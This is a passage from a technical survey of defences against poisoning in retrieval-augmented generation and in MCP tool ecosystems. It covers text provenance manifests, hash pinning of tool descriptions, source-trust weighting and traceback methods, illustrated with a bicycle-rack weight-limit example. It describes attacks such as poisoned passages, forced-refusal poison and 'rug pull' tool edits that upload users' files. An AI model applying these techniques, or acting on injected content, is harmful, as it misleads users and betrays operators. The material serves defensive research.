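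The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching a signed history, called a manifest, to photos, videos and other files. In February 2026, C2PA (2026) announced that version 2.3 extended manifests to plain text.

Plain text has no separate place for such data, so the scheme uses variation selectors, invisible Unicode characters that normally select a particular form of the character before them. There are 256, one for each possible byte value, so a program can write the whole manifest as a string of them. Readers see only the text, and the manifest can survive copying and pasting. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a background paper for the committee that maintains Unicode, Constable and Hadley (2026) objected that this use violates the Unicode Standard's rules for such characters.

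Version 2.4 of the C2PA specification offers three methods for attaching a manifest to text, according to Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. The publisher can append invisible characters to the text, put a labelled block in a comment or file header, or add a tag to a web page. Encypher sells related services and wrote the text part of the standard. The specification recommends invisible characters only where no other method is feasible, according to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library's documentation on docs.rs.

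The methods also hash differently. With the invisible method, the program removes the manifest and normalises the text before hashing, because copying may have changed how the characters are encoded. With the labelled block, it hashes the file's raw bytes without normalising them. A verifier that applies the wrong rule may report tampering where there was none.

The invisible method conflicts with defences against hidden text. If a 2,000-byte manifest were attached to a 500-character product description, about 80% of the characters in the combined text would be invisible. If RAGShield's normaliser removed variation selectors, RAGShield would block the description for losing more than 20% of its length. A system that uses both protections must extract and verify the manifest first, then strip the invisible characters and index the remaining text. With the web-page method, a crawler that stores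 only the visible description loses the manifest.

Adoption for text is hard to judge. C2PA reports that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of its credentials, but that figure covers all media. Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* describes a rollout from August 2026 that attaches C2PA metadata to AI-generated and AI-edited content, including text. Constable and Hadley suggest that the EU AI Act's requirement for machine-readable marks on AI-generated content may be driving the work on text. Neither C2PA nor Adobe reports how many product descriptions or database records carry a manifest. A mark for AI-generated text would do little against poisoning, because knowing whether a person or a language model wrote a weight limit does not show whether it is correct.

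### Tool descriptions that change after approval

AI agents already face in-place edits by authorised authors. Many agents find and call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The provider of a tool writes its description, which the language model uses to decide when and how to call the tool. In an attack known as a rug pull, the provider changes the description or behaviour after a user has approved the tool.

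*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reproduced the attack on a reference server. When the client requested the tool list a second time, the description of a directory-listing tool had changed, and the protocol gave no signal. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to such systems, notes that current clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes. It also warns of gradual drift, in which small changes that each look harmless add up to a malicious tool. Pinned hashes suit this case well because even the smallest change produces a mismatch.

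Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, proposed combining hashes with signatures and version numbers. ETDI stands for Enhanced Tool Definition Interface. It works as follows:

1. The provider signs a definition that contains the tool's name, description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions.
2. The user's software checks the signature and asks the user to approve the tool. It then stores the approved version number and a hash of the definition.
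3. When it receives the definition again, it compares both with the stored values.
4. If the version number is higher, or the content has changed under the same number, it asks the user to approve the tool again.

When a version is older than the approved one, the published pseudo-code logs a warning and leaves the decision to local policy. Without such a policy, the software would accept the old version and store it as approved, even if the provider had withdrawn it for a security flaw.

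ETDI can also miss the attack that Bhatt and colleagues use to motivate it. In their example, the provider of a wallpaper tool later changes the code on the server so that the tool searches the user's documents for financial data and uploads them. If the tool's definition stays the same, so does its hash. ETDI can include a hash of the tool's programming interface, but a provider can add a hidden upload without changing the interface. Bhatt and colleagues report no measurements of the design, and they list key management, repeated approval requests and the need for wide adoption among its difficulties.

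In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same inputs to 59 tools on 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses although their version numbers stayed the same. The changes were not necessarily malicious, but hashes of the tool definitions would have missed any that affected only behaviour. A pinned hash is more useful for product text, because the stored text is exactly what the search and the language model process.

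These remedies are still mostly proposals. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, describes an ETDI workflow that checks signatures when the software loads a tool and each time it calls one, with a registry that logs changes. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) has a companion proposal for an extension to MCP. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues noted that MCP's security group still listed tool identity and changes at runtime as open problems.

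### How often descriptions change

Pinning is practical only if descriptions change rarely enough for someone to check each change. Bharti measured this by comparing 120 snapshots of the official MCP registry, which covered 19,099 servers over 89 days in 2026. About 3.3% of the descriptions changed within 30 days, as did 11.9% of the full registry entries. Three quarters of the entries never changed during the study. In its last month, about 39 descriptions changed each day, or roughly two per 1,000 entries.

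A team could review 39 changes a day by hand. If listings changed at the same rate, a marketplace with a million of them would have about 2,000 changes a day, which would probably need automatic sorting first. The comparison is rough, since sellers may edit more often than tool providers.

Bharti also tested whether a reviewer could save work by watching only the entries that had changed most in the past. Checking the top 5% caught only about 20% of the existing servers whose descriptions changed next, because few of these servers had changed before. About half of all changes were on new servers, which had no history. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and rechecking the whole registry periodically. Rechecking it weekly would take about 2,700 checks a day.

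Without rechecking, a scanner's verdicts may not match the published text. Bharti runs a scanner that judges registry descriptions, and 747 of its 18,543 verdicts (4%) applied to text that was no longer published. In about half of these cases, the text was already out of date when the scanner judged it, because the scanner was using an old copy of the registry.

The study counts changes but does not estimate how many were malicious. It covers registry summaries of at most 100 characters, not the longer tool descriptions that language models receive. There were at most six snapshots a day, so a provider could have changed a description and restored it between two snapshots without either change appearing in the data. A marketplace can avoid this gap by recording every edit when the seller submits it.

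### When the attacker is the author

The main limit of signatures is that they don't prevent provider-side poisoning, because the seller's valid signature covers the poisoned text. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about software, that a signature proves who published the exact bytes but not what the software does.

The table shows the results of the two checks when different people change the rack's limit from 15 kg to 45 kg in an approved record.

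| Who makes the change | Signature check | Comparison with the pinned hash |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider without the key | Fails | Mismatch |
| Intruder with database access but no key | Fails | Mismatch, unless the intruder also replaces the hash |
| Insider with the key | Passes | Mismatch until someone approves the new version |
| Seller editing their own listing | Passes | Mismatch until someone approves the new version |

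The mismatch in the last two rows can usefully trigger a review, but a hash also flags every honest change. In the earlier marketplace example, with 100 poisoned edits among 10,000, it would flag all 10,000, and only 1% of the alarms would be correct. The marketplace would then have to judge each change. Hashing each field separately would reduce the work, because only changes to fields such as the weight limit would need review.

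A version history also allows rollback. Once someone confirms that the 45 kg limit is false, the marketplace can restore the last version it trusts without asking the seller to write a new one. It must also restore or recompute the embedding, or the search will keep ranking the listing by the poisoned text. Rollback doesn't help if the seller gave a false limit from the start, because there is no accurate version to restore.

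Signatures can also help hold a seller accountable. If only the seller holds the key, a signed edit is strong evidence that the seller wrote it, though the seller can still claim that the key was stolen. If the marketplace signs on the seller's behalf, the signature proves only that the marketplace accepted the edit from that account, so the evidence is no better than the marketplace's login records. Accountability also depends on knowing the seller's real identity, because a seller who can open a new account under another name after each ban has little reason to fear a signed record.

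## Source trust in ranking and in the answer

Once a system has identified who wrote a text, it can rank trusted sources higher, exclude doubtful ones when answering sensitive questions, or give the language model a label showing where each text came from. None of this depends on the wording, so source labels can limit the effect of edits too small for a text detector to catch. However, a label reflects the source's general record, and a single page from a good source can still be false.

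### Weighting similarity by trust

A simple way to combine relevance and trust is

score = similarity × trust^α,

where trust lies between 0 and 1 and the exponent α (alpha) sets how much it matters. At α = 0 the system ignores trust.

In the bicycle rack example, where a seller has changed the limit from 15 kg to 45 kg, suppose the search finds three pages with these invented scores:

| Page | Similarity | Trust | Score, α = 0 | Score, α = 0.25 | Score, α = 0.5 | Score, α = 1 |
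|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New repair workshop, 15 kg | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Seller, 45 kg | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Manufacturer, 15 kg | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

The workshop's accurate page ranks first when the system ignores trust. At α = 0.25 the seller's false page ranks first, because the workshop's page loses more of its score than the seller's does. A mild trust weighting can therefore make the results worse. The manufacturer's page overtakes the seller's once α exceeds ln(0.80/0.70) / ln(0.90/0.60), or about 0.33.

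At α = 1, no rewording can lift the seller's page to the top, because even with a perfect similarity of 1 it would score 0.60, below the manufacturer's 0.63. The same limit hurts the honest workshop, whose page cannot score above 0.40 however well it answers the question. New sources usually start with low trust because they have no record, and they have little chance to build one if their pages never appear.

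Someone who takes over the manufacturer's account benefits from the weighting. Changing 15 kg to 45 kg barely moves the embedding, so the page keeps its score. It ranks first at α = 1, but would rank third without the trust score. If the system passes the top two pages to the language model, both now list 45 kg, and the correct page is left out.

Trust doesn't affect how sources with the same trust score rank against each other. If two sellers both have a trust score of 0.60, only similarity determines whose listing ranks higher, so the seller with the better-tuned wording has the advantage. This is probably the most common case in a marketplace.

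For sensitive questions, the system can require a minimum trust score instead of adjusting the ranking. A minimum of 0.80 for questions about weight limits would leave only the manufacturer's page, while a question about how easy the rack is to fit could still draw on all three pages. If no page qualified, the system would have to decline to answer. A minimum also removes pages that might have contradicted the manufacturer's page if its site were hacked.

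### A test with fixed trust scores

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) tested the formula with α = 1. Its trust scores, set by hand, include 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government sources, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated text, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text.

The test collection had 120 health documents. Ten of these were misleading texts written to match the test queries, and all ten were labelled as user-generated or AI-generated. For each of ten queries, the system fetched 15 candidates by similarity, reordered them and kept five. Relevant documents filled 36 of the 50 places, up from 24 without the trust scores, but misleading documents fell only from 16 places to 14.

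Every query still returned at least one misleading document. The number fell for four queries, stayed the same for four and rose for two. A rise is possible because a user-generated text can outrank a clean AI-generated one, which has a lower trust score. It is more surprising that so many misleading documents remained, since a document with a trust score of 0.40 must be more than twice as similar to the query as a peer-reviewed paper to outrank it. Either few of the candidates came from better sources, or those that did matched the query poorly.

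The researchers also varied the gap between the highest and lowest trust scores, which has much the same effect as changing α. Precision was 0.50 without trust scores, 0.55 with a gap of 0.25, and 0.80 with gaps of 0.65 and 0.89. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from four queries.

The main test gave every misleading document an accurate, low-trust label. When misleading documents had better labels than they deserved, the method had more trouble suppressing them. A system should therefore take the label from a verified record, not from anything the uploader writes. *TriShieldRAG* also states an assumption about provenance tags for its trust weighting. Its trust and voting stages recover the correct answer only while poisoned texts are a minority of the results.

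### Estimating reliability from agreement

Nobody can set trust by hand for thousands of sellers. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, propose estimating it from how often a source agrees with others. Their method, RA-RAG, does this before the system goes live:

1. The system answers a set of fact-checking questions from each source separately. A filter replaces answers that the source's documents do not support with "I don't know".
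2. For each question, the sources vote on the answer. All votes have the same weight in the first round.
3. Each source's reliability r is the share of its answers that match the winning ones. Replies of "I don't know" do not count.
4. The source's new weight is N · r − 1, where N is the number of sources. The system repeats the vote with the new weights until they settle.

A published example shows how the weights can change the answer. Six sources were asked when season 8 of the TV series *Shameless* would return, and three answered. Two sources with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32 gave November 2018, and one with 0.89 gave November 2017, which is correct. A simple majority vote picks 2018. With N = 6, the weights for 2018 are 0.56 and 0.92, a total of 1.48, and the weight for 2017 is 4.34, so the weighted vote picks 2017.

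For each question, RA-RAG goes through the sources from most to least reliable and stops once four have supplied an answer. With 1,000 sources, this cut language model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

Hwang and colleagues tested the method with nine artificial sources, each covering 60% of the questions. Honest sources were right 90% of the time and adversarial ones 10%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B, which answered 25.3% of the questions correctly without any documents.

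| Method | 1 adversarial source | 4 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 61.2 | 45.8 | 40.9 | 29.4 |
| RobustRAG | 67.6 | 45.7 | 36.8 | 20.1 |
| Equal votes | 74.0 | 63.4 | 55.7 | 32.7 |
| RA-RAG | 73.7 | 69.6 | 67.2 | 55.8 |

The agreement-based method still worked when seven of nine sources were mostly false, because the false sources rarely agreed with one another. Each picked at random from nine wrong answers. With seven adversarial sources, an average question gets 3.9 false votes, including a few mistakes by the honest sources. These votes are spread over nine answers, so each wrong answer gets about 0.4 votes, while the correct answer gets 1.5.

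Coordinated attackers would remove this advantage. If all seven gave the same wrong answer whenever they answered falsely, that answer would get about 3.8 votes against 1.5, win most of the first round and make the honest sources look unreliable. The study did not test this case, although one person running several seller accounts could easily arrange it.

A single small edit hardly affects a source's reliability score. A seller who gives 199 correct answers and one false one still has a reliability of 0.995, so the false answer gets nearly full weight. Other sources can outvote it only if they cover the same fact. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge the related risk that a hacker could use a reliable source to publish false information before the next score update.

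They also estimated the reliability of two politicians and a news account on X by checking their claims against Google News. The estimates were 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, close to the true values of 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74. The politicians' claims were easy to check because they came from a fact-checking site and had wide coverage. The team expects more difficulty with specialised topics that few other sources cover, and the weight limit of one shop's rack is such a topic.

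### Showing the label to the language model

A system can also put the source label in the prompt and let the language model weigh it. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on GraphRAG, a form of RAG in which a language model turns the documents into a network of entities and relations. The paper's attack adds text containing false relations that affect several questions. Without a defence, it succeeded on 81% to 98% of questions, depending on the dataset.

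Most of the defences had little effect. Rewording the question lowered attack success by at most 2.9 percentage points, and letting the model use its own knowledge lowered it by at most 5.8. Comparing the model's reasoning across three answers caught roughly 10% of attacks on two datasets and none on a third. Perplexity barely separated poison written by GPT-4o from clean text, with an AUROC of 0.53.

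The simplest defence was the most effective. It added a sentence to each text rating its trustworthiness as 3 out of 5 for questionable sources and 5 out of 5 for clean ones. On one dataset of general knowledge questions, it reduced attack success from 89.2% to 45.7%.

This result probably overstates what labels would achieve in practice. The researchers knew which texts were poisoned, so every label was correct and no honest source received a low score. Even with these labels, nearly half of the attacks succeeded. The researchers do not report accuracy on unpoisoned questions. A compromised trusted source would presumably have received 5 out of 5.

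Language models respond to source names. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, product or place. They measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they added a source to each table. Using fictional sources and facts kept the models from relying on information from their training. All 13 preferred information with a named source to information without one, and 11 preferred both government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media users.

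The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, and follower counts are easy to inflate. Repeating a claim from less credible sources could reverse the models' preference for more credible ones. Fine-tuning reduced this effect by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences. Without such training, a seller with several accounts might outweigh an official source even when every label is correct.

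Asking the model to judge the sources itself seems to add little. In a small experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model rated the trustworthiness of the retrieved documents before rewriting its answer, and its score on the question set TruthfulQA rose from 85.03 to 85.19. *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found that models could detect contradictions in the retrieved evidence and still act on the poisoned claims. It argues for controlling which information reaches the part of the system that writes the answer. This favours having the software enforce a minimum trust level over leaving the decision to the model.

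### Three defence layers on building regulations

The most detailed test of a source filter is in Yingyan He's master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (November 2026). Yingyan He attacked a LightRAG system that answers questions about UK building regulations. LightRAG retrieves chunks of text together with descriptions from an automatically built graph. Most of the 150 questions were about specific values, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. The hypotheses and statistical tests were registered on October 4, before the first attack.

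An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the attacker's value, contained none of the required values and was not a refusal. An attack with five poisoned passages per question succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions (22%). A second attack, aimed at relations in the graph, succeeded on 22 questions.

This strict definition misses some harmful answers. In three further cases, a fabricated notice announced a 2026 amendment to a rule. All 18 answers repeated the false value as current, but ten still counted as correct because they also mentioned the real value as the older rule.

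He's thesis then tested three layers of defence in all eight combinations:

- The manifest filter ranks text chunks by similarity, source trust and signs of unusual text. A chunk gets a trust score of 2 if its document is on an approved list and has the right hash, and −1 if the system cannot trace it to the list. The gap is so large that the filter works as a minimum trust.
- The graph check removes relations that contradict a table of 145 approved values.
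- The answer check compares each sentence of the answer with the documents it cites, using an NLI model, and withholds the answer if they do not support it.

The tests used the graph attack, with 72 poisoned and 78 clean questions and three runs of each. In the table, a refusal counts as an incorrect answer.

| Layers | Attack success | Refused, poisoned questions | Correct, poisoned questions | Correct, clean questions |
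|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Manifest filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Graph check | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Filter and graph check | 1.9% | 0.9% | 84.3% | 91.0% |
| Filter and answer check | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |
| Graph and answer checks | 4.6% | 68.5% | 6.9% | 17.9% |
| All three | 0% | 79.6% | 16.7% | 23.1% |

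The two combinations with no successful attacks answered fewer than one in five poisoned questions correctly, so they look best only if attack success is the sole measure. With the manifest filter alone, a few attacks succeeded, but the system answered 86% of these questions correctly. Adding the answer check to the filter mostly replaced correct answers with refusals.

The answer check never found a contradiction. It withheld answers because it could not confirm them. This was partly because LightRAG cites whole files, so the NLI model compared each sentence with many unrelated passages. An answer check with precise citations might do much better. The graph check had almost no effect because its table covered only about half of the questions, and because the attack made false claims about where a rule applies, which a table of values cannot contradict.

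The manifest filter did not change accuracy on an unpoisoned index. The lower confidence limit was a loss of 4.6 percentage points, just within the registered margin of five. A variant that used a different path through the graph lost 32 points. The filter's good result follows partly from the test's design, because every document in the clean index was on the approved list and had the same trust score.

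The study has other limits. It covers one system and one language model, with an index of only two long documents. It did not test the defences against the more successful text attack. The attacker could add documents but not change existing ones, so the study did not test whether the hash check detects in-place edits.

### Text without a label

An approved list can also block honest documents that nobody has added to it yet. To measure this effect, the thesis used 20 questions that depended on a genuine 2026 amendment to the fire safety guidance, with the manifest filter on throughout.

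| Amendment | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Not in the index | 3 |
| In the index but not on the approved list | 17 |
| In the index and on the approved list | 16 |

The filter should have blocked the unlisted amendment, yet the system answered just as well as when the amendment was listed. When a user asks a question, the filter removes the unlisted document's chunks, but descriptions made from that document still go into the prompt. LightRAG creates these descriptions when a document arrives, using a language model to extract entities and relations and describe each one briefly. It then merges descriptions of the same entity from different documents and stores the result without recording where each part came from.

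The thesis by He confirmed this by recording the prompts for 16 of the questions, three times each. The amendment's wording appeared in the graph descriptions for 14 of those questions and never in the text chunks.

Poisoned claims also reached the model through the graph descriptions. With only the manifest filter on, attacks still succeeded in five of 216 answers to poisoned questions, and none of the five answers cited an injected chunk. In a later run, all six prompts recorded for two such questions contained the false claim in the graph descriptions, and none contained it in the chunks. Two questions are too few to show how often this happens, but they do show that the filter does not cover everything the model reads.

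### Labels on derived data

Every chunk, summary and embedding that the system makes from a text therefore needs a source label that records the original document and its version, so that the system can apply the same trust rule wherever the content appears. Liang and colleagues propose carrying trust scores through indexing, retrieval and generation, but they tested only the simpler version, which adds a sentence to the text. They added that sentence before indexing, so the language model could have copied it into the graph descriptions, but it didn't have to.

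Trust is harder to score when a summary merges several documents. If a description combines nine documents with a trust of 0.90 and one with 0.10, the average is 0.82. The description would pass a minimum of 0.80 even if its only statement about the weight limit came from the untrusted document. Using the lowest score would block it, but then anyone could suppress a good description by adding one low-trust document about the same product. A safer design keeps each source's statements separate and merges only those that meet the minimum for the question, although this needs more storage and more computation per query.

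The thesis recommends checking documents against the approved list before indexing, so that unlisted ones never reach the graph. This would have kept out the poison, but also the genuine amendment. Without the amendment, the system answered only three of the 20 questions correctly, so how much such a rule would reduce accuracy depends on how quickly someone approves real updates.

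## Tracing a wrong answer back to the edited text

A wrong answer may still reveal an edit that passed every check. The operator can then trace the answer back to the text it came from. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways such an error can surface: a developer finds it in testing, a user reports it, a fact-checking system flags it, or a detector raises an alarm. Because tracing starts from a known error, the operator doesn't have to guess in advance what a poisoned text looks like.

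### Masking and replay

The basic method needs a log of the question, the retrieved texts exactly as they appeared in the prompt, and the answer. An investigator hides one part of the prompt, reruns the language model with everything else the same, and checks whether the answer changes.

In the bicycle rack example, suppose the system repeats the seller's false limit of 45 kg. The log contains a delivery page, a customer review and this product page: "Steel bicycle rack for touring. Fits wheels from 26 to 29 inches. Carries up to 45 kg. Comes with bolts." With idealised results, the trace would go as follows:

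| Hidden part | Answer on replay |
|---|---|
| Delivery page | 45 kg |
| Customer review | 45 kg |
| Whole product page | No limit found |
| "Steel bicycle rack for touring." | 45 kg |
| "Fits wheels from 26 to 29 inches." | 45 kg |
| "Carries up to 45 kg." | No limit found |
| "Comes with bolts." | 45 kg |
| "Carries up to" | 45 kg |
| "45 kg" | No limit found |

Nine replays are enough because the investigator splits up only the page that matters, and then only the sentence that matters.

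The trace shows what the answer depends on, but not whether it is false. If the page had given the correct limit of 15 kg, hiding "15 kg" would also have changed the answer, so someone still has to check the page's figure against the manufacturer's data. With a version history, the investigator could instead restore each changed word to its old form and replay the question, which takes at most six replays for a six-word edit. The studies below did not test this shortcut.

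A language model may answer the same prompt differently on two runs, which can also mislead the investigator. Suppose it answers "45 kg" only 80% of the time when the false figure is visible. If the investigator hides ten harmless parts once each, there is an 89% chance that at least one will seem to have caused the answer. Hiding each part in three separate runs, and counting it only if the answer changes every time, reduces that chance to about 8%, provided the runs are independent.

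Repeated facts cause a different error. If 45 kg also appears in the review, hiding either text alone leaves the answer unchanged, so neither appears to have caused it. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), a study of long documents with text and images, distinguishes removing one copy, which tests whether that copy is necessary, from removing every copy, which tests whether the answer depends on the fact.

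The Shapley value, a method for dividing credit among contributors, avoids this problem by averaging a text's effect over all combinations of the other texts. In the rack example, the product page and the review would each get half the credit and the delivery page none. But ten texts have 1,024 combinations, so the amount of computation grows quickly as texts are added. *TracLLM* (2025) searches long prompts more efficiently, but still takes more than 100 seconds per case in Wang and colleagues' tests.

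AttnTrace takes about 10 seconds because it uses the model's attention weights instead of replaying the model many times. It scores each text by its few most heavily weighted tokens. It also repeats the measurement on random subsets of the texts, so that two texts with the same false claim don't always split the attention between them. On HotpotQA, 95% of the texts it flagged were malicious, and it flagged 95% of the malicious texts, compared with 80% on both measures for TracLLM. If the original model is closed, the investigator can use an open model instead.

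Asking the model which text it relied on takes less computation but is unreliable. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B to name the document whose removal would change its decision most, then removed each document in turn to check. The model named the right one for only 26% of 200 questions.

### Tracing to a passage

RAGForensics looks for whole passages that support the reported answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe these steps:

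1. The system takes the question and the reported wrong answer, and retrieves the five best-matching passages from the database.
2. For each passage, a language model judges whether the text pushes towards that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true.
3. The system removes the passages judged to be poisoned and searches again. It stops once it has found five clean ones.

The test used three question sets and three attacks, with 50 wrong answers for each combination and five poisoned passages per question. RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones. If a trace examines five clean passages and the errors are independent, a 2.7% error rate means that about one trace in eight wrongly flags at least one of them.

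The researchers also tried disguising the poisoned text in two ways. One added a sentence claiming that the text supported the correct answer, and the other inserted the correct answer itself. The miss rate stayed below 5%.

RAGForensics did much worse when the poison made the system refuse to answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, tested it alongside their own method, RAGOrigin, which relies less on one model's judgement:

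1. RAGOrigin ranks the database by similarity to the question and takes the passages in groups of five. The language model answers from each group separately. The search stops when half of the groups no longer produce the wrong answer.
2. Each passage in these groups gets three scores: its similarity to the question, how well it helps a small open model predict the question's wording, and how likely that model is to give the wrong answer from this passage alone.
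3. RAGOrigin puts the three scores on a common scale and averages them. K-means clustering then splits the passages into two groups, and the higher-scoring group counts as poisoned.

The table gives the range of results on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with 100 wrong answers for each attack and question set.

| Method and error | Five attacks that plant an answer | Four attacks that force a refusal |
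|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics, poison missed | 0–1% | 54–87% |
| RAGForensics, clean text accused | 2–6% | 0–4% |
| RAGOrigin, poison missed | 0% | 0% |
| RAGOrigin, clean text accused | 0–3% | 0–3% |

After the operator removed everything that RAGForensics had flagged, refusal attacks still succeeded 55% to 97% of the time across five question sets. They never succeeded after the operator removed what RAGOrigin had flagged. The researchers attribute RAGForensics's misses to instructions in the poisoned text that misled its judging model.

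RAGOrigin also handled rewording, missing at most 2% of the poisoned texts when users paraphrased the target question or reported the wrong answer in their own words. On Natural Questions, its accuracy stayed at 97% or higher against attackers who knew the method and padded their texts with clean passages, mixed in poison for other questions, or added strings designed to lower the scores. Accuracy was at least 96% when two poisoned texts worked only as a pair.

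These results probably overstate how well RAGOrigin would find one small edit, because the tests normally inserted five or more poisoned passages written for the question. Two of RAGOrigin's three scores measure how closely a passage fits the question, and an unedited page may fit better than an edited one.

Suppose RAGOrigin examines ten passages and only the edited page supports the wrong answer. On the third score, the edited page is three standard deviations above the mean and the others are a third of a standard deviation below it. Averaging the three scores reduces that lead to 1.11. An unedited page that scores two standard deviations higher than the edited page on each of the other two scores gains 1.33, so it looks more suspicious overall.

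The clustering step also splits the passages into two groups even when all of them are clean or all are poisoned. In a version of RAGOrigin that examined only the top five passages, the miss rate reached 80% for one attack.

### When three words in a good record are bad

Removing a whole passage to undo a small edit deletes more text than necessary. If the rack's page has 600 characters and the false figure "45 kg" has five, more than 99% of the deleted text was harmless. Shoppers lose the wheel sizes and the list of parts, and the product may disappear from the search results. Replacing the false figure with the true one would keep the rest of the page available.

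Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, developed RAGCharacter to find the responsible words. It logs the complete prompt and the position of every passage in it. When the answer matches wording in one of the passages, RAGCharacter can trace it as follows:

1. It finds the highest-ranked passage that contains the wrong answer, masks those words and replays the prompt. If the error disappears, the trace ends.
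2. Otherwise, it masks up to five passages one at a time and selects the one with the largest effect.
3. It masks up to five sentences within that passage, then up to 12 shorter phrases.
4. It repeatedly halves the best span, up to six times, but never below four characters.
5. If the error persists with that span hidden, it starts another round, up to a total of three.

In the paper's example, a system wrongly answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia. One retrieved passage correctly says that Sydney is the largest city but not the capital, and another falsely calls it the capital. A word search for "Sydney" would flag both. Replaying the query with each passage masked in turn identifies the source, because the error disappears only when the false passage is masked.

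Cui and Liu tested RAGCharacter with five attacks and six language models. They measured how well the marked characters matched the poisoned ones using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A perfect match scores 1.0, while marking the whole 600-character rack page would score 0.017. The table gives the range of average scores over the five attacks and the share of marked characters that were not poison.

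| Method | Natural Questions, F1 | Natural Questions, wrongly marked | MS MARCO, F1 | MS MARCO, wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics, whole passages | 0.03–0.14 | 93–98% | 0.10–0.34 | 76–95% |
| RAGOrigin, whole passages | 0.03–0.14 | 93–98% | 0.10–0.34 | 76–95% |
| RAGForensics, adapted to find words | 0.36–0.72 | 29–71% | 0.28–0.66 | 33–81% |
| RAGOrigin, adapted to find words | 0.38–0.82 | 18–71% | 0.38–0.70 | 31–69% |
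| RAGCharacter | 0.85–0.98 | 0–13% | 0.77–0.95 | 0–18% |

The whole-passage rows are averages over all six language models, while the other rows are averages over the four open ones. The whole-passage methods almost inevitably score low because they were not designed to mark individual words. The adapted versions are a fairer comparison, though Cui and Liu built them themselves and call them best-effort.

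RAGCharacter has an advantage when the false answer appears word for word in the poisoned text, as with a plainly altered weight limit, because it uses that wording to choose where to look. It may never start a trace for an edit that only implies a false conclusion. On MS MARCO, between 25% and 48% of responses from five of the models matched none of the planted answers. The accuracy figures exclude these responses, some of which may have been correct.

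Cui and Liu allow the attacker to modify existing records, but all five attacks they tested were designed to add new passages. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often RAGCharacter would find one changed figure in a genuine listing. The replays also keep the retrieved passages fixed, so the operator should run the full search again after correcting the listing and its embedding.

### Token influence

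Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, propose a check that runs before the system answers. Their method, TRACE, looks for influential words that recur in several retrieved texts. The influence of token i is

Influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ₓᵢ log P(y | x₁, …, xₙ)‖,

where xᵢ is the token's embedding and y is a fixed phrase, "Yes, the answer is:". The formula measures how strongly the probability of that phrase responds to a small change in the embedding.

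TRACE first lists the five most influential tokens in each text, leaving out punctuation, common words and words from the question. If a word or phrase recurs in enough texts, TRACE replaces the fixed phrase with it and measures influence again. It raises an alarm if influential words still recur. These words often include the attacker's chosen answer.

With balanced settings, TRACE detected 88% of the poisoned retrievals and raised false alarms on 13% of the clean ones, averaged over three models and three question sets. It identified at least part of the attacker's answer in 81% of cases. With more sensitive settings, it detected 95% to 100% of the poisoned retrievals, compared with 85% to 99% for RAGForensics running on the same models, but that comparison does not include false alarms.

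False alarms are more common when honest texts agree. The researchers found 17 questions for which at least three clean passages supported the correct answer, and tested each with three models. TRACE raised an alarm in 20 of the 51 tests, or 39%. Several shops that all list the correct weight limit could easily trigger a false alarm.

A single edited listing poses the opposite problem because its false figure doesn't recur. The researchers say that isolated poisoned documents, and possibly paraphrased answers, fall outside what they have validated. Measuring token influence within one listing might still help an investigator choose which words to mask first, but the researchers did not test this.

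The methods also differ in what they need and how much they cost:

| Method | What it finds | What it needs | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | Passages | The reported answer and the current database | One model call per passage examined |
| RAGOrigin | Passages | The same, plus an open model for scoring | About 2 seconds on eight GPUs, and at most $0.0004 in fees |
| RAGCharacter | Words or characters | The reported answer and the logged prompt | One replay at best, or roughly 30 to 36 per round |
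| TRACE | Words that recur across texts | The retrieved texts and access to the model's gradients | 1 to 9 seconds |

### Reports and logs

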